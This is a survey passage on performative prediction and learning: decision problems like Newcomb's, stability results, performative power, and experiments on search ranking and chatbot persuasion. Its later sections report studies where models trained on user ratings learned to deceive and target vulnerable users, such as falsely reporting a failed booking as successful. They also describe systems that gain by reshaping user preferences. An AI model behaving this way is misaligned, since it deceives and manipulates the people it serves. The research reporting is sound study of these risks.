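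Influence through data doesn't contradict the theorems, which describe what a competent agent must know but not how it could have learned it. It can, however, prevent an agent from meeting their conditions. For example, the lender that turned down every applicant from one town would do badly at a goal of making sound loans there, so the theorems would guarantee nothing about its model of the town.

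Influence through policy remains excluded, because the transition probabilities in these theorems do not depend on the agent's policy. The method of extracting a model also relies on this assumption. Richens and colleagues question the agent about many goals and combine its answers into a single table of probabilities. If other people adjust their behaviour to the agent's current goal, the probabilities differ from one goal to the next, and the combined table may not describe the world under any of them.

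## What happens when the world responds to the agent's whole policy?

Bell and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to watch a cat video but decides against it because she knows the site would then recommend little else. She is responding to the site's policy, its rule for choosing recommendations, rather than to any recommendation it has made. Her response affects how well each recommendation works.

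As with the careful self-driving cars, testing one action at a time doesn't show how people will respond once they know the policy. Other drivers have to infer a car's policy from its behaviour, but with some agents, people may be able to read the code or run a copy. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) studies environments that simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in hypothetical situations. The paper argues that an agent can do well across many such environments only if it can reflect on its own behaviour.

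### Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor put the million in the opaque box only if he expected the agent to leave the other one. Whatever the opaque box contains, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. Yet agents who take one box usually leave with a million, and agents who take both usually don't. (Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, and evidential decision theory recommends taking one.)

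Bell and colleagues use smaller payoffs, with 5 in the transparent box and 10 or nothing in the opaque one. Their predictor knows the agent's policy, including any probabilities in it, but not how a random choice will turn out. If the agent takes only the opaque box with probability p, that box is full with probability p. Taking it alone then earns 10p on average, taking both earns 10p + 5, and the policy as a whole earns 5 + 5p.

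In their version of Death in Damascus, the man gets a reward of 10 if he survives and 0 if he meets Death. Death goes to each city with the same probability as the man does.

| Problem | Policy | Average reward from each action under that policy | Average reward from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | Always take both boxes | One box 0, both boxes 5 | 5 |
| Newcomb | Toss a coin | One box 5, both boxes 10 | 7.5 |
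| Newcomb | Always take one box | One box 10, both boxes 15 | 10 |
| Damascus | Always go to Damascus | Damascus 0, Aleppo 10 | 0 |
| Damascus | Toss a coin | Damascus 5, Aleppo 5 | 5 |
| Damascus | Always go to Aleppo | Damascus 10, Aleppo 0 | 0 |

In Newcomb's problem the best policy is to always take one box, but this isn't ratifiable, because an agent that follows it would earn more on any given day by taking both. In Death in Damascus the best policy is ratifiable, but it requires the agent to choose between the cities by flipping a coin.

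### Why learners end up with both boxes

Many reinforcement learning systems estimate the average reward from each action, usually take the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally try the others. Suppose such a system starts Newcomb's problem by choosing with a coin toss. It finds that taking one box earns 5 on average and taking both earns 10, so it takes both more often. The predictor then fills the opaque box less often. Both estimates fall, but the gap between them remains 5, so the system keeps shifting toward both boxes until it nearly always takes them. Its average reward falls from 7.5 to about 5, even though its estimates were accurate throughout.

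Bell and colleagues prove that such learners can converge only to ratifiable policies. This holds if the learner eventually takes only the actions with the highest estimates, and if its estimates become accurate when its policy settles down. If it settled on a policy that wasn't ratifiable, its estimates would come to show that some other action earns more under that policy, and it would switch. In Newcomb's problem the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, which earns half as much as the best policy.

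When there are several ratifiable policies, the learner may reach a poor one. Suppose an agent plays against an opponent who follows the same policy, and earns 2 if both choose left, 1 if both choose right, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing left is ratifiable, but so are always choosing right, which earns 1, and choosing left a third of the time, which earns only 0.67 on average.

A learner that stops exploring can do better. If it happens to settle on taking one box before it has learned what taking both would earn, nothing in its experience will lead it to change. Bell and colleagues' theorem for learners with limited exploration requires only that the actions the learner keeps taking be equally good, and a policy that always takes the same action meets that condition.

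The result also depends on what the predictor predicts. In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor predicts the action itself with some fixed accuracy, even if the agent tries to randomise. With 90 percent accuracy, taking one box earns 9 on average and taking both earns 6. This is an ordinary decision process in which rewards depend only on the action, and the same learner would take one box. Bell and colleagues think their version is more realistic for AI, because someone with a program's code may know its probabilities without knowing which action it will draw.

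### Learners that never settle

In Death in Damascus, some learners can't converge. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimated reward, except in rare random trials. It goes to Damascus until its estimate for Damascus falls below its estimate for Aleppo, then goes to Aleppo until the reverse happens. Its destination each day is almost certain, so Death is almost always there. As the random trials become rarer, its average reward approaches zero, whereas choosing by coin toss would earn an average of 5.

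A softmax learner does better on a similar problem. It takes each action with a probability that rises smoothly with the action's estimated value, and over time it increasingly favors the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues tested one on a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo still earns 5. The best and only ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, which earns an average of 6.7. The learner reliably found this policy if its preference for the highest estimate strengthened slowly enough.

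But they construct a problem with three actions where a softmax learner moves away from the only ratifiable policy whenever it comes close. They suspect the same happens in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the agent's probabilities, if the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning. In their simulations, ε-greedy learners cycled through the moves, and each cycle took longer than the last.

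Bell and colleagues expect that most real environments respond only partly to an agent's policy. For example, most of what surrounds a self-driving car responds only to what the car does, so the usual methods may still work well there. They also mention learning the value of whole policies instead of single actions, but it is unclear how practical this would be.

### Policies that are stable in the environments they produce

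Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extend the theory of performative prediction from predictive models to agents that act. In their model, each policy π produces a decision process M(π) with its own rewards and transition probabilities. A policy is performatively stable if it is the best one for the environment it produces. It is performatively optimal if no policy earns more when each runs in the environment it produces. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is stable even though taking only one is optimal.

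One example has a single state and two actions, which we can picture as two fishing grounds. If a boat goes to ground A on a share θ of days, A yields 0.5 − 0.2θ per day and B yields 0.5 + 0.2θ, since fishing at A depletes it and lets B recover. The only stable policy is always to fish at B, which yields 0.5 per day. Going to A on a quarter of days would yield an average of 0.525 per day. But B would then yield 0.55 and A only 0.45, so a captain who compared these yields would go back to fishing at B every day.

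Mandal and colleagues study repeated retraining, which is harder to analyse for policies than for predictors. The transition probabilities limit how much time an agent can spend in each state, so a change in the environment also changes which patterns of behaviour are possible. In addition, the learner observes the new environment only along the paths its own policy takes.

They prove that retraining converges to a stable policy under two conditions. The environment must change at most in proportion to the change in the agent's behaviour, with constants ε_r for rewards and ε_p for transitions. The learner must also pay a penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions, with a strength λ of more than

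12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴,

where S is the number of states and γ, the discount factor, is how much a reward is worth relative to the same reward one step earlier.

This condition is very demanding. With 10 states, a discount factor of 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, λ must be about two million. If rewards are at most 1, the agent can earn at most 10 in total, so the penalty would make it practically ignore rewards and spread its time as evenly as it could. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so retraining may well converge with a much smaller penalty. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanovic, 2024) extends the convergence result to larger environments with a linear structure and bounds how far apart the stable and optimal policies can be.

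### Searching for the optimal policy

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives the first method that provably gets close to an optimal policy in a polynomial number of steps. The method changes the current policy slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, deploys both versions, and compares their total rewards. After trying many directions, it moves the policy a little towards the directions that earned more reward.

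Comparing whole policies takes into account how the world responds to each one, which the action-by-action learner missed. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin would compare taking one box 51 percent of the time, which earns 7.55, with taking one box 49 percent of the time, which earns 7.45, and so would move towards taking one box.

The proof assumes that the environment changes smoothly with the policy and that the agent visits every state often enough, whatever its policy. It also adds a bonus for random behaviour, which must be large enough to outweigh the environment's response. Otherwise the search could stop at a policy that no small change improves, although a very different one would be better. The policy the search finds maximises the rewards and the bonus together, so it always keeps some randomness.

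The number of policy evaluations grows with the fourth power of the desired precision, so making the error ten times smaller takes at least 10,000 times as many. Each evaluation requires deploying a policy, waiting for the environment to respond to it, and then measuring the reward. This is feasible in a simulation, but other drivers might take months to get used to each new version of a car.

### Doing without the sensitivity assumption

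Opponents often violate the assumption that small changes in policy have small effects, because a slight change in an agent's policy can make them switch to a completely different reply. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, therefore lets the learner draw a policy at random from a mixture before each episode. Farina and Perdomo showed that a stable mixture always exists for predictions, however abruptly people react, but Mandal finds that one may not exist for agents that act over several steps.

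The environment responds to the policy the agent draws from a mixture, not to the mixture itself. A mixture of the policies "go to Damascus" and "go to Aleppo" would therefore not help the man against Death, who would see which one he had drawn. He would need a single policy that picks the city at random.

Mandal distinguishes two kinds of stability. A mixture is globally stable if no single policy would have earned more on average in the environments that the mixture produces. It is locally stable if no slight change would have helped. Mandal proves that a standard learning method always approaches local stability, even if the environment responds arbitrarily and discontinuously. Halving the remaining gap takes about four times as many rounds.

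Global stability can be impossible. In Mandal's example, an agent chooses between two actions, or doors, at each of a series of stages. The same door is safe at every stage, and the other may end the run. The environment makes the safe door the one that gives the deployed policy the lower chance of survival.

Suppose there are ten stages, the dangerous door carries a 20 percent risk, and the learner mixes two policies that choose almost at random, one leaning slightly left and the other slightly right. Each policy survives about 35 percent of the time. The left door is safe in half of the runs, so changing the choice at any single stage gains nothing on average. But always going left would survive every run in which left is safe and 11 percent of the others, or 55 percent overall. The mixture is therefore locally but not globally stable, and Mandal proves that no other mixture is globally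 stable either.

If all the possible transition probabilities lie within a distance ε_P of some common set, the gap from global stability can shrink to γε_P/(1 − γ)³ or less, even if the environment changes abruptly within that range. With ε_P = 0.01 and γ = 0.5, this bound is 0.04, when the most an agent can earn is 2. With γ = 0.9, which describes an agent that plans further ahead, the bound is 9 out of a possible 10, so it guarantees almost nothing. Mandal also proves that no learner with a limited number of trial runs can guarantee a gap below about 0.011 when γ = 0.9. The best possible guarantee for that agent could be anywhere between 0.011 and 9.

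Even perfect stability doesn't help in Newcomb's problem. The test for stability compares policies while holding fixed the chance that the box is full, so the only stable mixture always takes both boxes.

### Agents that predict one another

An environment often responds to an agent's policy because other agents in the environment are trying to predict that agent. The agent may be trying to predict them too. A Bayesian agent does this by giving a prior probability to each strategy the others might be following, then updating these probabilities as it watches them play.

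In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that this can work in a game that the same players repeat forever. If each player gives the others' true strategies positive prior probability and always chooses what is best given her beliefs, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, so that eventually nobody could gain much by changing strategy alone. The condition on the prior is called a grain of truth.

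Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, explain the condition with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both players consider only strategies of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever". A player's best reply is to cooperate until the other seems likely to defect soon, and then to defect first. This reply has the same form, so each player's actual strategy is one the other considers. But if they also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer among the strategies they consider.

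Enlarging the list therefore doesn't necessarily help, because it also changes the best replies. John Nachbar's impossibility results (1997, 2005) identify properties that no list containing a grain of truth can combine. Matching pennies shows the kind of conflict involved. In this game, Ann wins if the two coins match, and Ben wins if they differ. If neither randomises and each can predict the other, Ann will make the coins match and Ben will make them differ, which is impossible.

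Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, consider players who don't know one another's payoffs. A rational player acts on her prediction of her opponent. If he changes his plans after seeing her action, her prediction becomes wrong. Foster and Young prove that in some games, perfectly rational players can't learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. Their predicted probabilities remain substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time. The public forecaster has the same problem, except that these players reveal their predictions through their actions.

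Leike and colleagues look for a large class of strategies that contains the best replies to its own members. They use a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about whether a program will output 1 with more than a given probability. The program may itself consult the oracle, so it could ask whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, and then output whichever is less likely. To avoid a paradox, the oracle may answer at random when the true probability equals the one in the question. If it gives each answer half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so neither answer is wrong. The man in Damascus avoids his paradox in the same way, by tossing a coin.

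The class consists of every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can compute. It contains all ordinary computable strategies and the best strategies for Bayesian agents whose beliefs cover the whole class. No computer can implement a reflective oracle exactly, but a program can approximate at least one such oracle better and better, although it cannot determine how close its approximation is at any point.

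The 2016 paper did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, as Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They supply the missing proof for Bayesian players who know which repeated game they are playing.

If the players don't know the game, a grain of truth isn't enough. Suppose Ann is almost certain that she will never earn anything again if she stops repeating heads, heads, tails. Ben believes the same about ever playing tails. Ann then wins two rounds in three. Ben could win every round by playing the opposite of her pattern, but he never dares to try. Both players may give the truth some probability and still never gather the evidence that would convince them of it.

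Leike and colleagues solve this with Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were true. This makes the agents explore enough to approach a Nash equilibrium in any computable environment. The result is consistent with Foster and Young's, which is about perfectly rational players, because an agent using Thompson sampling sometimes does things it doesn't expect to be best.

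Testing for an equilibrium still means checking whether one agent could do better while the other agents' strategies stay fixed. Suppose two copies of the same program play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Both would be better off if the program cooperated. But if one copy treats the other's choice as fixed, defecting looks better whatever that choice is, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

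### Planning for the worst case

Giving the truth a positive prior probability is harder outside games, because the real world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complicated. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author introduced in 2020, doesn't require a complete description of the world. A hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over that set.

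Suppose the man in Damascus knows only that Death will be in one city or the other. Choosing either city guarantees him nothing, but tossing a coin earns 5 on average wherever Death is, so he tosses a coin without needing a theory of how Death predicts him. In Newcomb's problem, however, if the agent knows only that the opaque box may be full or empty, the worst case is an empty box, and the agent should take both boxes. To take only the opaque box, it needs hypotheses that also describe how the contents depend on its policy.

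*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, from May 2026, describes the first working implementation of an infra-Bayesian agent, for simple problems with a single state. One experiment used Newcomb's problem with 1 in the transparent box, 10 or nothing in the opaque box, and a predictor of accuracy α. Switching from always taking both boxes to always taking only the opaque one raises the opaque box's expected contents by 10(2α − 1) but forfeits the 1 in the transparent box. Taking only the opaque box is therefore better if α is above 0.55. Over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the better policy on each side of this threshold.

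The agent had nothing to learn, though, because the researchers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. Its success came from comparing policies instead of actions. An ordinary agent that compared policies by their average reward would have made the same choice.

The worst-case rule mattered more in the other experiments, which tested agents on slot machines. In one, the first machine's chance of paying out was between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's was between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism could change both at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second machine, which guaranteed it an average reward of at least 0.4. It would have done so however often the first machine paid out, because it could learn nothing about the next step from past results. A Bayesian agent's choice depended on its prior, although with a uniform prior it would also have preferred the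 second machine.

In another experiment, one machine paid out 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent. In "risky" worlds, each pull of the better-paying machine also had a chance of losing 1,000, about 1 percent judging by the reported results. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky, while the Bayesian agents started with a definite probability.

| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophic loss | Median regret |
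|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expected 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expected 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expected 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution made it give up nearly everything it could have gained. Its regret was close to that of an agent that always used the worse machine, which would have been about 40. These worlds did not respond to the agent's policy, so the results are evidence about caution under uncertainty, not about being predicted.

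### What is a world model of?

The theorems about capable agents treat a world model as a single table of the probability of each next state after each action. If the world responds to the agent's policy, each policy has a different table, so "the agent has a world model" could mean several things.

The agent might have only the table for its current policy. For example, an agent that always takes both boxes can know that the opaque box is empty. This is accurate as long as its policy doesn't change, but it wrongly implies that a policy of taking only the opaque box would get nothing. *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf, 2026) describes a common training loop that produces models of this kind. The agent deploys a policy, fits a model to the resulting data, finds the best policy for that model, then deploys that policy and repeats the process.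 The model depends on the policy even if the environment follows fixed rules, because the policy determines which data the agent collects.

A more complete model would cover the whole function from policies to tables. This is easy for Newcomb's problem, because the chance of a full box equals p. A car company would need to know how other drivers would behave around every style of driving it might adopt, including ones it has never tried. To estimate this from a few deployed styles, it would have to assume that similar styles get similar responses. That assumption would fail in Mandal's example with the doors, where a tiny change in policy can switch which door is safe.

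Sometimes the agent can recover a single table by adding other people's expectations to the state. If drivers learn about the car only from what they have seen it do, then each careful stop changes what they expect, which affects how they drive next time. The world then responds to actions, but slowly. This doesn't work for a predictor who reads the agent's code before the agent has acted. To model that predictor, the agent must include its own policy among the causes of what happens, so it needs a model of itself.

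An infra-Bayesian agent can have a deliberately incomplete model, which limits what might happen but assigns no probabilities within those limits. Such a model can be enough to act well, as in Death in Damascus, but an observer couldn't use it to predict where Death will be.

These differences matter to anyone who extracts a model from a trained agent to predict how the agent would affect the world after further training. If a learner always takes both boxes, a model extracted from it could correctly show that the opaque box is empty. But if the learner were retrained to take only the opaque box, that box would be full.

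## How strongly do real AI systems shape what they predict?

A guarantee that depends on weak influence is useful only if someone can check that the influence is weak. For example, repeated retraining is guaranteed to converge only if changing the model changes the data little enough. No known dataset records a whole distribution map, which gives the data distribution that each possible model would produce, but researchers have measured how much search engines and chatbots can change what people click on, buy and believe.

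### Performative power

Morgenstern recognised that a monopoly forecast would have a different effect from one of several competing forecasts, according to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a way to measure such differences. A firm's performative power is the largest average change it could cause in people's data by changing its algorithm:

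P = the largest value, over the firm's possible actions a, of the average of dist(z(u), z_a(u)) over all people u.

Here z(u) is person u's current data, z_a(u) is what that data would be if the firm took action a, and dist measures the distance between them. For a video site, z might be the hours a person spends watching a certain kind of video.

In the bank example, let z be each bank's chance of failure, and suppose the forecaster now publishes 0.5 for every bank. In version A, publishing 0 or 1 instead would move the chance of failure by 30 percentage points, so her power is 0.3. Her power is 0.4 in version B and 1 in version C. Power also depends on the starting point. If she were publishing 0 in version A, she could raise the chance of failure from 20 to 80 percent, so her power would be 0.6.

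A firm with little power can't gain much by steering people. Hardt and colleagues prove that if it trains a model on data from any earlier model, the new model's performative risk is at most 4LP above the lowest possible, where L again measures how strongly the loss responds to the data. Every model's data lie within P of the current data, so the data from any two models are at most 2P apart, and switching between them changes a model's loss by at most 2LP. The new model does at least as well on the old data as the optimal model does. Judging each model on its own data instead changes each loss by at most 2LP, so the new model's risk is at most 4LP higher.

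For the Brier score, L is 1, so a forecaster with a power of 0.01 could improve her score by at most 0.04 through steering. The bound is not very informative when influence is strong. In version A it is 1.2, which is more than the worst possible Brier score, although the actual gap between the stable and optimal forecasts is only 0.05.

Competition can reduce a forecaster's power to shape what it predicts. Suppose two newspapers publish forecasts in version A, and depositors react to the average of the two. If one newspaper prints 50 percent, the other does best by printing 50 percent too. Printing zero would lower the chance of failure only to 35 percent, and its expected score would worsen from 0.25 to 0.35. But if the newspapers agreed to print zero together, each would score 0.20, just as a monopoly would. Hardt and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. When many equally powerful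 firms share a population, their equilibrium approaches a stable point, while firms that collude would choose the optimal point. In their model, a firm has more power if it can tailor its decisions to each person.

### Moving a search result down one place

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. The case raised the question of how much traffic a search engine can redirect by rearranging its results page. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) tested this in *An engine not a camera* without access to Google's algorithm.

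Researchers gave 85 volunteers a browser extension that could change a search results page before it appeared. For each search, the extension chose at random whether to leave the page alone, swap two of the top three results, or hide the advertisements and shopping boxes. This took about 40 milliseconds, and people in an initial test round gave no sign of noticing. Between September 2023 and January 2024, the extension recorded 56,971 clicks, nearly all of them on Google.

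In its usual place, the top result got 43 percent of clicks. When the extension moved it down one place, it got 24 percent, losing 44 percent of its traffic. Moving it down two places lowered its share by 27 percentage points. On pages with a shopping box, it lost 66 percent of its clicks when it was moved down one place and boxes and advertisements also appeared above the results.

Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues infer that all these rankings are close to performatively stable, at least compared with other rankings that treat every user alike. A search engine that learned only which result got the most clicks would therefore tend to confirm whatever order it already used. The order still wasn't arbitrary, because the result Google ranked first got more clicks in first place than other results did when the extension put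 them first.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the same experiment to illustrate how much of a website's total traffic Google could control. Their hypothetical shopping site gets 80 percent of its search visitors from Google, 70 percent of them while it ranks first or second. If demotion removes about 53 percent of those visits, Google can influence 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30 percent, of the site's traffic. The 53 percent comes from the experiment, reduced to allow for the second position, but the other two figures are assumptions.

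The volunteers were people the researchers knew or contacted personally, so the exact percentages may not hold for everyone. The experiment also has the same limitation as the test of the self-driving car that chose its style at random each morning. It measured how people react to a page, but not how they would react to a search engine they knew ranked pages this way. They might come to trust the top result less or switch to another search engine. In the Commission's investigation, an experiment on Bing had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the worse results.

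*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a later experiment that lasted long enough for people to change some of their habits. Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 Americans and, for a randomly chosen group, removed the AI-written summaries that Google puts on many results pages for up to two weeks. On searches that would trigger a summary, people clicked on 0.61 ordinary results per search without the summary and 0.38 with it, a fall of 38 percent. (A later article by Agarwal and Sen puts the fall at 39.8 percent.) The effect came mainly from summaries at the top of the page. Removing the summaries didn't change how often people searched or how satisfied they were with their searches.

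This gives a lower bound on Google's power over visits to other websites, though Agarwal and Sen don't present it as a measurement of performative power. The bound doesn't include how publishers respond. They might write less if fewer people visit, which would leave less material for future summaries.

### Changing what people buy and believe

A chatbot can influence a choice more than the order of a list does. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep. They secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

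| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Share who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked them near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

Fewer than a quarter of the people who talked to the persuasive chatbot without labels noticed any bias. Most people who wanted to keep their book rather than take a dollar still wanted to keep it after they learned about the sponsorship.

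Chatbots can also change political opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. AI systems moved agreement about 13 points further than a chat on an unrelated topic. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it 8.3 points. The debaters had chosen the topics and could win £1,000 for the best performance.

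The advantage seems to come from how much the AI can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that current chatbots are also more effective than political advertising.

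These studies put people into conversations meant to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot to use for eight weeks. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, this chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of it. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation.

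Eight weeks of covert argument changed support for the policy by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation changed it by 21. On a finer scale of attitudes, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, respectively. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make people sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026) argues more broadly in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive ability found in these studies has not produced visible effects in the real world.

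The covert chatbot had little effect on politics but a large effect on book sales. One plausible reason is that shoppers had asked for advice about books they didn't know, whereas the political chatbot had to wait for its topic to come up and then argue against an opinion people already held.

Even a small effect on opinions can have a large effect on an event that depends on them. Suppose a forecaster expects a referendum to be tied, with a standard deviation of 2 points in the final vote share. If a chatbot moved everyone's support 1 point in the same direction, the chance of that side winning would rise from 50 to about 69 percent. A model that predicts vote shares would then have little influence on its target, while a model that predicts the winner could have a lot. (The chatbot in the eight-week experiment argued against both sides, so its effects on the overall vote would partly cancel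 out.)

These experiments show how much an AI system can influence people when instructed to. In each one, the researchers told the system what to promote or which side to argue, and nothing it gained depended on a forecast. The experiments therefore don't show that AI systems change people in order to make their own predictions come true. Whether a system would influence people without instructions depends on how developers train it.

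### When training rewards influence

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, by Krueger and colleagues, shows why population-based training, which copies the most successful learners, can bring out hidden incentives. In one small simulation, a learner could give up some immediate reward to get more at the next step. Its own objective counted only immediate reward, but selection between learners also depended on later reward, so learners that made the sacrifice could spread. In another simulation, a news recommender trained this way became accurate faster, while its simulated readers' interests drifted further.

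The paper's remedy is to keep moving learners between copies of the environment. If a recommender makes its readers more predictable, a different recommender then benefits, so the change no longer helps the first one get selected. Moving learners this way would be harder for a company with only one population of users.

Language models can learn to influence people more directly if developers train them on users' ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained models to get good ratings from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive those users. For example, a booking assistant could get a better rating by claiming that a failed booking had succeeded.

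When only 2 percent of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target them, while treating everyone else properly. Additional safety training and filtering by another model helped in some cases, but in others made the manipulation subtler.

Performative power would not reveal this kind of targeting, because it is an average. Suppose z is 1 if a user follows some harmful advice and 0 otherwise. A model that could change the behaviour of only 2 percent of users would have a power of 0.02. A company could correctly conclude that its model had little influence overall, even though the model completely controlled whether its most vulnerable users followed the advice.

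The users in these experiments were language models, so the results show what behavior training can produce but not how often that behavior would fool real people.

### When people's preferences are the target

A system that tries to give people what they want has a further problem if it can change what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They replace the single reward function of an ordinary Markov decision process with one that depends on the person's current preferences, which the system's actions can change.

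Suppose a reader values an hour of long articles at 6 and an hour of short videos at 4. If an app shows her only articles, her preferences stay the same. If it shows her only videos, after a month she values videos at 9 and articles at 2.

| What the app shows | Value by her original preferences | Value by the preferences she ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 6 | 6 |
| Videos | 4 | 9 |

Both policies are performatively stable because the reader comes to prefer whichever format she has been given, articles or videos. An app that learns from her latest ratings would therefore keep whichever policy it already had. An app that optimized for the highest eventual ratings would choose videos, and so would have an incentive to change her preferences.

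Judging everything by her original preferences would remove that reason, but it would also count against a music course that taught her to love opera. Forbidding the app to change her preferences at all would rule out the course too. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each one either allows influence that people wouldn't want or is too cautious. They also find that making a system give less weight to the future can help, but only partly.

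In version A of the bank example, people can choose between two equally good forecasts by comparing how many banks survive under each. The reader's case has no such independent standard, because her preferences were supposed to be the standard.

### From experiments to the constants in the theorems

Experiments like these can show that influence is too strong for a theorem to apply, but they can't easily show that it is weak enough. Suppose a company deploys two models whose parameters are 0.2 apart, and the resulting failure rates differ by 10 percentage points. The sensitivity ε must then be at least 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, but it could be much higher, because another pair of models might differ more. The convergence theorem needs an upper limit on ε, so applying it requires an assumption about all the models nobody has tried. In version C, a forecaster who tested only 0.6 and 0.9 would see no failures.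 She might conclude that her forecasts have no influence, although any forecast below 0.5 would make every bank fail.

| Experiment | What it could estimate | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, on search order | A lower bound on performative power over clicks | How users would respond to a lasting change |
| Agarwal and Sen, on AI summaries | A lower bound on power over visits to other sites | How publishers would respond |
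| Salvi and colleagues, on book sales | The distance between the data that two policies produce | How a model's own predictions would affect what it promotes |
| Hackenburg and colleagues and Velez and colleagues, on opinions | How far a system's actions can move opinions | The reaction to a forecast about those opinions |
| Williams, Carroll and colleagues, on user ratings | Whether training finds policies that steer users | How strongly real users would react |

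The search experiment also shows why power and sensitivity can be very different. Suppose a search engine gives two pages scores of 0.7001 and 0.7000. Raising the lower score by slightly more than 0.0001 swaps them, and the first page might lose 19 percent of all clicks on that search. The change in its share of clicks is nearly 1,900 times the change in the score. Over millions of searches, the gaps between scores vary, so a small change in the algorithm swaps only a few pairs and the total effect may be smooth. The theorems that require low sensitivity might therefore hold for the search engine's traffic as a whole, but not for a particular website.

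To infer a platform's power from individual reactions, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also assume that people don't affect one another. This is reasonable for searches over a short period, since users rarely see what others click on. It fails for bank runs, where each depositor's best choice depends on what the others do. If researchers showed a frightening forecast to one depositor in a hundred, they could learn how those few people react, but the bank could easily pay them all, so the experiment wouldn't show what happens when every depositor sees the forecast. To measure the reaction function, they would have to vary the forecast between banks, showing all of a bank's depositors the same one, and some of the banks might fail as a result.
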